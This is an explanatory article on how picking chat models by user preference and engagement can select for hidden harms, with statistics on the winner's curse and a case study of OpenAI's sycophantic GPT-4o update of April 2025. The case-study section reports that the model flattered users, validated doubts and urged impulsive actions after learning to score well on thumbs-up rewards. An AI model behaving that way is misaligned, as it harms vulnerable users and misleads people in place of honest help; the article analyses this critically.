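# How choosing among many candidate models by user preference can select for hidden harms

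## How a chat model is chosen from many candidates

Companies that run chat assistants such as ChatGPT regularly replace the language model behind the product. Each time, they make many versions, called candidates, put them through a series of tests and release one. The last test is often an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different candidates and compares averages between the groups, or arms. The company releases the candidate that scores best on a chosen measure, which is often based on what users like or how much they use the product.

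Every score contains some luck, and the data used to pick the winner are usually also used to judge how good it is. Selective inference is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. There is also a safety problem, because people can like a model for traits that do them no good. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that test users had liked but that turned out to be noticeably sycophantic.

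### Where candidates come from

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model, so one training run can yield dozens of candidates. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces more. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes averaging recent checkpoints over three different stretches of training and keeping whichever average did best on benchmarks.

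Candidates also differ in how they are trained. After training a model on huge amounts of text, developers fine-tune it on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and training then makes highly rated responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Giving any one signal more weight produces a different model. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them, so a candidate may include several changes that each looked good when tested alone.

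The easiest candidates to make are new system prompts, which need no training. A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator puts before every conversation, and rewriting it immediately changes how the model behaves. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents study recent conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, and draft new system prompts. In each round, one to three of these prompts go to users after clinicians have reviewed them.

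New candidates can appear quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions into reward signals, retrains its coding model, runs it through automatic evaluations and releases the result. The whole loop takes about five hours.

### How the funnel narrows

User traffic is scarce, so companies use it only to test candidates that have passed cheaper tests. OpenAI described its stages in May 2025: automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality; long sessions in which in-house experts simply use the model ("vibe checks"); safety evaluations; and an A/B test on a small number of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar process for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta screens checkpoints with public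 benchmarks, side-by-side comparisons by human annotators, and reward models, which learn from such comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. A model must pass automatic safety checks and a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, before it goes into production. The A/B test lasts seven days and typically gives each arm 10% of traffic.

Safety checks in these funnels mostly eliminate candidates, and the user test ranks the rest. For Ash, Zhu and colleagues first drop any prompt that does worse on their offline safety or sycophancy tests, then promote whichever remaining prompt raises next-day return visits the most. Under this rule, a prompt that barely passes the offline tests and raises return visits by 3% beats one that passes easily and raises them by 2%.

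Candidate models are ranked by a number, such as a preference metric or an engagement metric. A preference metric measures what users like, for example the share of responses that get a thumbs-up. Emoji reactions can also be used, and Meta has experimented with its "love" reaction as a signal. An engagement metric measures how much people use the product, for example the share of users who come back the next day. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and cares less about time spent or clicks, reasoning that people come back to something useful.

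Nie and colleagues use two engagement metrics. Breadth is the fraction of periods in the test week when a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of use among users who were active at all. Depth can rise when light users leave and drop out of the average, so it needs to be read together with breadth.

Convenience strongly influences which metric a company picks. Zhu and colleagues considered the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression, but chose next-day return because software logs it automatically, while surveys burden users and some people stop responding. They defend this choice with data showing that heavier users of Ash also improved more on the PHQ-9. This is fairly weak support, because people who are getting better may be the ones who keep using the app. Even if use does help, a prompt could bring people back more often without helping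 them more.

### Reading an A/B test

Suppose a company gives 2,000 users the current model and 2,000 others a candidate, then counts how many return the next day. 800 users of the current model (40.0%) return, as do 868 users of the candidate (43.4%). The candidate's estimated effect is the difference, 3.4 percentage points. Its true effect is the difference the company would find if it could test an unlimited number of such users. Nobody observes the true effect, but suppose it is 2 points.

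The estimate misses the truth because 2,000 people are a sample, and another 2,000 would have behaved a little differently. The standard error measures the typical size of that miss. For two proportions $p_A$ and $p_B$ with $n$ users in each arm it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}},$$

which comes to about 1.56 points here. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many users.

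A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, in this case from 0.3 to 6.5 points. If the company ran many such tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant by the usual convention. The corresponding p-value, about 0.03, is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good.

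A false positive is a significant result for a candidate with no true effect. At the 95% level, 5% of tests of such candidates give a false positive, and in half of those the candidate appears to be better. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. With 2,000 users per arm, an estimate must exceed roughly 3.05 points to be significant, and the power to detect a true effect of 2 points is only about 25%. Raising the power to the usual 80% would take about 9,500 users per arm.

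Real product tests often have low statistical power. Nie and colleagues say their own early tests had this problem, with some intervals including zero, but they were encouraged that the estimates were all in the same direction. On Ash, where each test ran for about 48 hours, seven of eight rounds produced a winner with a positive estimate, but only two of those met the 95% threshold that the company's testing platform uses.

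### The GitHub Copilot funnel

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), describes in unusual detail how a model is selected, though the model is not a chat assistant. It produces Copilot's inline suggestions, which are edits proposed in a code editor as a programmer types. The teams take a checkpoint every 100 training steps and run each one on only 19 test cases. Another language model compares each answer with known good and bad answers and marks it pass or fail. When a checkpoint does well, the teams may test others near it, such as every tenth step from 350 to 450 if step 400 looks strong. Promising checkpoints go on to four larger benchmarks, then to use by the team and human evaluation studies, and a few reach an A/B test.

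In the two training runs that produced released models, scores on the small screen ranged from 14 to 19 passes and fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. Each released checkpoint had the top score in its run. The teams note that these scores are not independent evidence of quality, because they used the same 19 cases to select the checkpoints.

During early development, team members using the product noticed that the model was inserting correct code in the wrong place, often a line or a few lines off. Neither the existing benchmarks nor the online experiments had caught the problem, so the teams wrote the 19 cases around failures of this kind.

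Over two phases of development, 223 training runs led to 24 candidates in A/B tests. The results tables cover 12 metrics, including recurring engagement, which is the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days. Several metrics act as guardrails. To pass, a candidate must achieve its intended improvement with no statistically significant worsening on any guardrail. A test with low power will miss many real declines, which makes the guardrail condition easy to meet. The teams acknowledge this, and they also hold a candidate back when the intervals are too wide to rule out a decline or when hands-on testing finds a problem.

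Twenty of the 24 candidates completed their tests. With 12 metrics each, that makes 240 comparisons, and at the 5% level about 12 would be significant even if no candidate differed from the control. The Microsoft teams did not adjust their p-values for this. In the test behind the final release, dismissed suggestions fell by 10.06% (p = 0.045) and recurring engagement rose by 2.93% (p = 0.022). Neither result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, but the improvements in speed do. The teams report all of this themselves and add that choosing candidates by their A/B results can inflate the reported effects.

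They also checked whether offline benchmarks predicted user behaviour. Across the 20 completed experiments, none of the correlations they show between the two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of correlations they examined. The early stages of selection may still be useful for catching known faults, but there is little evidence that they pick the candidates users will respond to best.

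### Predicting engagement before users see the model

Meta has tried to close that gap for a conversational assistant. Offline predictions are attractive there because an A/B test takes seven days and typically resolves only a handful of the candidates that teams would like to compare. But these predictions can fail badly. When Nie and colleagues tested the twelfth version of their social chatbot, a reward model rated its answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, yet engagement depth was 2.9% lower in the A/B test.

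Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, built their evaluator in three parts. A fixed suite supplies 4,832 cases from logged conversations, and each candidate writes the next reply. A classifier trained on past logs then scores every reply by predicting whether the user will start a new session within six hours. Finally, a calibration formula uses the difference between the candidate's average score and the control's, along with a few other facts about the two models, to predict the change in engagement that an A/B test would find.

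The predictions were checked against 489 contrasts from 27 experiments, each comparing one candidate arm with its control. The main result rests on 113 contrasts from eight experiments that ran after the formula was fixed. Each contrast's seven-day A/B result is classed as significantly positive, significantly negative or unresolved. The evaluator predicts up or down only when its own interval excludes zero.

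The summary score, F1, combines two fractions. Precision is the share of calls that turn out right. Recall is the share of real movers, meaning contrasts with a significant A/B result, that the evaluator called correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either fraction is low, and it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{calls made} + \text{real movers}}.$$

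The evaluator made 75 calls, of which 58 were right, and there were 68 real movers. This gives a precision of 77.3%, a recall of 85.3% and an F1 of 81.1% (116/143). The raw classifier score, without the calibration formula, reached 34.3%. In 31 cases the raw score predicted the opposite of what happened, which the full evaluator never did.

The gap between 81.1% and 34.3% that appears to favor calibration comes almost entirely from one kind of comparison. Meta sorts its models into capability tiers, and the formula includes whether the candidate's tier is higher than, lower than or the same as the control's.

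| Contrasts | Score | Calls made | Real movers | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Raw classifier | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| Different tiers (35) | Full evaluator | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | Raw classifier | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| Same tier (78) | Full evaluator | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

When the two models came from different tiers, the raw score almost always favored the wrong one, and adding tier information corrected this. Within a tier, the gain is 3.7 points, and Li and colleagues say they have not established that it is real. Teams at Meta use the evaluator to decide which checkpoints to test in an experiment and which system prompts to promote, and those choices mostly involve models from one tier. The relevant figure for those teams is therefore 66.7%, with about four calls in ten failing to match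 a significant A/B result. Li and colleagues also chose to split the results by tier after they knew the outcomes. Still, a ranking can be useful without being very accurate, and the evaluator made no wrong-direction calls on the same-tier comparisons.

They write, "The optimization target is not user welfare." The six-hour label is the same whether a person returns because the answer helped or because it did not, and they warn that tuning a system toward this target can reward needlessly long interaction. They add that the evaluator could screen out a candidate that helps an underrepresented group but barely changes the average. They recommend using the evaluator only to decide which candidates get tested, and leaving launch decisions to randomised experiments and human review.

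That restriction helps, but it still allows the company to select for engagement at an earlier stage. If the company uses predicted engagement to decide which checkpoints enter the A/B test, and measured engagement to choose among those, the winner has beaten many more rivals than the test included. Each added rival makes it more likely that the winner came first through luck or because it keeps people coming back for a bad reason. The winner may therefore be worse than its score suggests, and the company may have selected other traits along with its high engagement.

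## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done best in its user tests, and withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI explained what happened in a short statement issued just after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer post-mortem dated 2 May. Most of the remaining detail comes from a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

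OpenAI explains how it trained the model and why it went ahead with the launch, but doesn't mention other candidate versions. The public knows about those only from the Times.

### How HH won

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for this update, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the product team had by then made daily and weekly return rates an important measure of success.

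OpenAI gives less detail about the result, saying only that the few people who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Its tests cover thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but it does not say which of these the new model did well on. Neither OpenAI nor the Times gives the number of versions built, the number of users in each test group, the length of the test or the size of HH's lead.

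HH also went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Three employees remember testers naming sycophancy as a problem, but OpenAI's post-mortem describes a weaker warning. It says that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. The accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, or if OpenAI means only that nobody had put sycophancy on the list of things to test for. Still, someone who read only the post-mortem would think that the testers had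 just a vague unease.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because a few experienced people disliked it. It launched the model, citing positive signals from test users, and in its post-mortem called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake of the whole episode was that OpenAI had let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

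### Release and return to GG

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI says the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

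Test users liked HH, and most other people may well have liked it too. The public complaints came from what the Times calls OpenAI's "most vocal users", and an A/B test compares averages, so a model can win even if some users hate it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders whether HH was a far better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test measured what it was supposed to, and a larger test of the same kind would have given the same result.

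OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and described its behaviour as "more balanced". But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also describe an earlier sign of trouble in March, before HH's general release, when company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

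An A/B test usually compares a candidate with the model already in use, which in April was GG, and GG was already sycophantic. Even if OpenAI had measured sycophancy in the test, the comparison would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG. A series of updates could each pass such a test and together produce a very sycophantic model.

### Deaths and crises

Lawsuits and press reports allege links between GPT-4o and particular deaths and mental-health crises, but the dates often make HH an unlikely main cause. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It does not sort the cases by model version.

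Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents contend that GPT-4o's human-like manner and sycophancy led to his death (Fortune, 2025). He began talking with ChatGPT in September 2024, and HH reached all users only on 25 April 2025, so earlier versions must have produced nearly all of what he read.

Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who died by suicide at the start of July 2025, two months after the rollback. Her mother's lawyers blame a series of GPT-4o updates, including some that came after HH. They write that the model had become more servile by the end of April, and their first example is a reply from 21 April. The HH rollout began three days later, so the reply came from the version already in use unless Carrier was in the A/B test.

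Florida sued in June 2026. In the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the claims but has yet to prove them. According to PPC Land, the state quotes OpenAI's own April 2025 statement on sycophancy.

OpenAI's internal test results may come out in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) predicts that the plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records. The litigation is moving slowly. The judge didn't approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August, according to MLex's *San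 Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### What OpenAI promised

In the post-mortem, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and listed six other changes. Under the most important change, OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a model, based on rough measures or expert judgement, even when A/B results looked good. Model Behavior's objection could have been enough to stop HH under that rule.

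The company also said it would:

- give more weight to hands-on testing in final decisions;
- in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch, in an "alpha" phase;
- improve its offline evaluations and its A/B tests;
- check models more thoroughly against the Model Spec, its published rules for how they should behave;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

In its earlier statement, OpenAI had said it was also revising its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

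Most of these commitments make it easier to reject a bad candidate. OpenAI did not say how sycophantic a model must be for the company to block its release, or whether it would still use users' preferences and return visits to choose among the candidates that passed. Usage remained a goal. The Times reports that in October 2025 Turley pointed staff to a memo that called for 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

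### Training, selection and missing measurement

A sycophantic model may have reached the public for any or all of three reasons. OpenAI may have trained the model to be sycophantic by rewarding it for pleasing users, picked an especially sycophantic version out of several, or failed to check for sycophancy.

There is fairly direct evidence that training contributed to the sycophancy. The update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Times reports that teams who examined what went into HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to score well on it without giving better answers.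 He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, as is the case with thumbs ratings.

The other changes in the update included improvements to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more flattering. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering answer 1 point less than a candid one, and two changes to training each make flattery worth 0.6 points more. With either change alone, flattery still scores 0.4 points lower, so training discourages it, but with both it scores 0.2 points higher, and training encourages it. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem. They could find it by testing the combined model, as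 OpenAI did, but only if they measured flattery.

The thumbs signal may not be the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a comparison between HH and the same model trained without the signal. The signal was also new in the April update, so it cannot explain why GG was sycophantic. Other kinds of user feedback may have contributed to GG's sycophancy, since The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers.

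Much less is known about the effect of selection. If the employees are right, HH beat the other finalists because users preferred it and came back to it. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how sycophantic the others were. For example, if there were five finalists and all scored about 70 out of 100 for sycophancy, OpenAI would have released a sycophantic model whichever one it picked, and training would be to blame. If HH scored 70 and the other four scored about 30, choosing HH would have done most of the damage. Both possibilities fit the public facts. They are especially hard to tell apart when the company uses the same kind of preference data to train the candidates and to choose among them, since both steps then favour the same traits.

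Selection can also do harm that nobody intends. If return rates help decide which version a company releases, it can end up with a model that keeps people coming back even though nobody set out to train one. Lambert argues that the episode was an error and that people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories are not thinking about user retention at all. That may be true of the trainers, but the product team was watching return rates.

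The evidence is strongest for the failure to measure sycophancy, because OpenAI admits it. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The Times adds that sycophancy tests were under way at the time, and that Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022.

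A sycophancy test might not have stopped HH. OpenAI launched it despite a warning from the people whose job was to judge the model's tone. A poor score would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling, but OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against good results on nearly everything else. When OpenAI returned to GG, it accepted some sycophancy to keep the gains in mathematics and coding, which suggests it might have made a similar choice with HH. But it decided to return to GG in a hurry, and the alternative was HH.

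Outsiders could say more about each cause if they had sycophancy scores for GG, HH, the losing finalists, and a copy of HH trained without the thumbs signal. Even then, they might not be able to divide up the blame. Suppose HH would have been harmless without the thumbs signal, another finalist would have been fine, and a sycophancy test would have stopped the launch. Then fixing the training, the selection or the testing alone would have prevented the whole episode, and it would make no sense to say that training was, for example, 50% responsible.

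## Why the best-scoring candidate looks better than it is

OpenAI has not said how far ahead of the other finalists HH finished in its user tests, but the measured lead was probably too large because of what statisticians call the winner's curse. A candidate finishes first partly because it is good and partly because of luck in the tests, and that luck does not carry over to the public release.

### The best of twenty identical models

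A measured score is a true value plus an error. For candidate $i$,

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is the sampling error. The error averages zero, so the score of a candidate chosen in advance is right on average. The top score is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come top when its error happens to be positive.

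The sum is easiest when all the candidates are equally good, since the one with the largest error then wins. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error $s$, the winner's score is too high by $s \times m(N)$ on average. Here $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general integral, which for the largest draw becomes

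$$m(N) = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the probability density of one draw at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that the other $N-1$ draws all fall below $x$. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a quick approximation for the expected value of the highest draw, $(0.2069\ln(\ln N)+0.942)^4$, which is very close to the exact values.

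| Candidates, $N$ | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m(N)$ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

Most of the overestimate in the best score comes from the first few candidates. Going from one candidate to ten adds 1.54 standard errors to it, and going from ten to 200 adds only another 1.2.

Suppose a company tests 20 candidates, and 40% of users would return the next day whichever one they got. With 9,600 users per candidate, each measured rate has a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 such measurements is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best-scoring candidate will show a return rate of about 40.93% ($0.5 \times 1.87 \approx 0.93$). The company would think it had found an improvement of nearly a point, but if it tested the winner again on new users, the return rate would be about 40%.

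Comparing the winner with a control group does not help. The control's error averages zero, so the winner's expected lead over the control is still 0.93 points. (It would be wrong to multiply $m(20)$ by the larger standard error of the difference, 0.71 points. All 20 candidates share the control's error, so it cannot help one of them beat another.)

Ash, the mental-health chatbot, had a winner with a positive estimate in seven of its eight rounds, but this is weak evidence of real improvement. If a round tests three new prompts that have no effect, the best of the three will still beat the control three times out of four. If every round had tested three such prompts, seven or more of the eight would have had a positive winner about 37% of the time. There is probably some real improvement, because some rounds tested fewer than three prompts and two of the winners reached the 95% threshold.

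A company can suffer the winner's curse even with one candidate if it launches only when the result is significant. In the earlier example with 2,000 users per arm, the true effect was 2 points, but an estimate had to exceed about 3.05 points to be significant. Every significant estimate is therefore at least a point too high, and their average is about 4 points, twice the true effect.

### False positives and the shared control

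Luck also gives each useless candidate a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the control. If 20 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such false positive would be

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%.$$

The comparisons are usually not independent, because the candidates share a control group. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) point out that two candidates' leads over the same comparator have a correlation of 1/2 even when the candidates' scores are independent. If the control group contains unusually few returning users, all 20 candidates look good at once. Allowing for this correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 40% to about 21%.

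The expected number of false positives is still 0.5, so they must come in clusters, averaging between two and three when there are any. A company that sees three significant winners in one test may think they confirm each other, but a single control group that scored low by chance could explain all three.

### When the candidates really differ

Real candidates are not identical, so a high score is partly deserved. Suppose their true values are normally distributed around an average $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$. The best guess at a candidate's true value, given its score, is then

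$$\mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\hat{\mu}_i-\mu_0).$$

This is called shrinkage because it moves every score towards the average, and it moves them further when the test is noisier. When $\tau$ and $s$ are equal, it halves the candidate's apparent advantage.

If the true return rates in the 20-candidate example vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 0.71 points, because they also include the errors. The winner will score about 41.32% on average, and shrinkage lowers this to 40.66%, which matches the winner's average true rate. The exaggeration is 0.66 points, compared with 0.93 when the candidates were identical. In a correction to their earlier paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) also found in simulations that the expected disappointment falls as the true values get further apart.

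Meta uses a form of shrinkage on its A/B tests. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) use past experiments to estimate the typical spread of true effects, then shrink new estimates towards zero. A fixed shrinkage factor can shrink large effects too much. With $\tau$ and $s$ both at 0.5, it would cut an estimate of 4 points to 2. Their method assumes a wider spread when the estimate is large, so it would cut 4 points only to about 3.8, while cutting 1 point to 0.56. This makes more sense if very large estimates are usually real than if they usually come from logging errors.

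A shrunken estimate needs no further correction because its candidate won, as long as the assumed distribution is right, since the formula already gives the best guess for any candidate with that score. Mudd and colleagues describe a case that does need more correction, in which a company tests one change several times and estimates its effect using only the tests that the change passed. The assumed distribution can also be wrong. If a company estimates the distribution's spread from years of varied product changes and then applies it to 20 nearly identical checkpoints, it will shrink their scores too little.

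### A wrong estimate and a wrong choice

An exaggerated score does not mean that the company picked the wrong candidate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two problems. They define regret as the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one selected. They also measure the winner's curse in two ways, by comparing the winner's score either with its own true value (the selective version) or with the true value of the best candidate (the global version). The three are linked by an identity:

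$$\text{selective curse} - \text{global curse} = \text{regret}.$$

In the example with real differences, the best of the 20 candidates has an expected return rate of 40.93%, and the winner's true rate is 40.66% on average, so the regret is 0.27 points. The winner's score of 41.32% exaggerates its own true rate by 0.66 points and is 0.39 points above even the best candidate's true rate. With 20 identical candidates, the exaggeration was larger, but the regret was zero because every choice was equally good.

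Picking the top score is usually still a good idea. It gives the company a model 0.66 points better than a random pick. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, taking the highest raw average was the best way to keep regret low, even where it gave a badly biased estimate of the winner's value. They also warn that removing bias can add variance. A company that insists on an unbiased estimate may become so unsure of a good challenger that it keeps the old model.

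Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if every candidate is tested on the same number of users, but it can change the ranking if some are tested on many more users than others. Suppose one candidate scores 42.0% with a standard error of 1 point, and another scores 41.5% with a standard error of 0.25 points. Using the same average and spread as before, the first shrinks to 40.4% and the second to 41.2%, so the company should pick the second, even though its raw score is lower.

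### Corrections and what they guarantee

The right correction depends on what the company wants to claim. If it wants to say that a candidate really beats the control, it can control the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all the comparisons. The Bonferroni correction does this whether or not the comparisons are independent. Šidák's correction is slightly less strict but assumes independence. Dunnett's method accounts for the fact that all the candidates are compared with the same control. In the 20-candidate test, a lead must exceed 1.39 points to be significant without correction, 2.14 points with Bonferroni and about 2.06 points with Dunnett.

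These methods make it harder for a useless candidate to pass, but they don't correct the estimates for candidates that do pass. They make the exaggeration worse, because a candidate needs more luck to pass a stricter threshold. In the test with 2,000 users per arm and a true effect of 2 points, a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons would require an estimate of about 4.7 points, more than twice the true effect.

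Family-wise control can be too strict for a company that runs hundreds of experiments and launches many of the changes. Such a company might prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results it calls significant. It would then launch a few useless changes but miss fewer good ones. The guarantee holds on average over many decisions, so it is less helpful for deciding whether to trust a particular winner.

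An ordinary 95% confidence interval around a winner's score contains the true value less than 95% of the time. Some methods restore the 95% on average across whichever candidates might have won. Conditional inference gives a stronger guarantee, that if candidate A wins, its interval would contain A's true value in at least 95% of the repetitions of the test that A won. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to show when this matters. After drug A comes top, someone asking how well it works needs the conditional guarantee. The average guarantee may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the winning treatment, whichever it is, has become more effective.

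One established conditional method for getting the stronger guarantee can produce extremely wide, even infinite, intervals when the runner-up's score is close to the winner's. Bakshi and colleagues avoid this by adding a little randomness to the choice, so that the top scorer usually wins but a close rival sometimes does. Because they know exactly how likely each candidate was to be picked, they can correct for the selection. In their first example, the older method's intervals were nearly 500% longer than theirs. A company using their method would sometimes have to release its second-best scorer, which may be hard to explain to a product team, but the expected loss is small and the company can set a limit on it.

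The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new users, alongside a new control group. The new errors had no influence on the choice, so the new estimate is unbiased. This works only if the company reports the second result whatever it is. If it retests five candidates and announces the best, the winner's curse comes back. (Whether to make such a test a condition of release is a question for later.)

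A company without enough users for a second test can split the data from the first, choosing the winner on one half and measuring it on the other. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's score, but makes the choice itself worse because it uses only half the data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on any one split by making many. Its method is for developers who tune prompts on benchmark questions. They fix a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In experiments on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

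### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies rarely publish the scores of candidates they reject, so the best public evidence about large-scale selection comes from a leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. They acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

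In their simulation, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected top score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper still gives a much larger figure, about 100 points from 10 variants.) They also entered two copies of the same model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the gap between the two copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher-scoring of two copies still gains about 6 points on average from noise of that size. LMArena also said that any provider may test as many variants as the system has room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It estimated that the boost was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and fades to zero as new votes arrive.

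The gap between 50 points and 11 comes mostly from what each side counts as bias. An unsigned note setting out the operators' case, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes sampling noise with real differences between variants. The appendix to Singh and colleagues' paper does treat these separately, and its numbers allow a rough check. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of 6.34 points. The best of 20 identical variants would therefore be about 12 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14. (The appendix says 17.7 for 50, because it replaces $m(N)$ with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is too large.)

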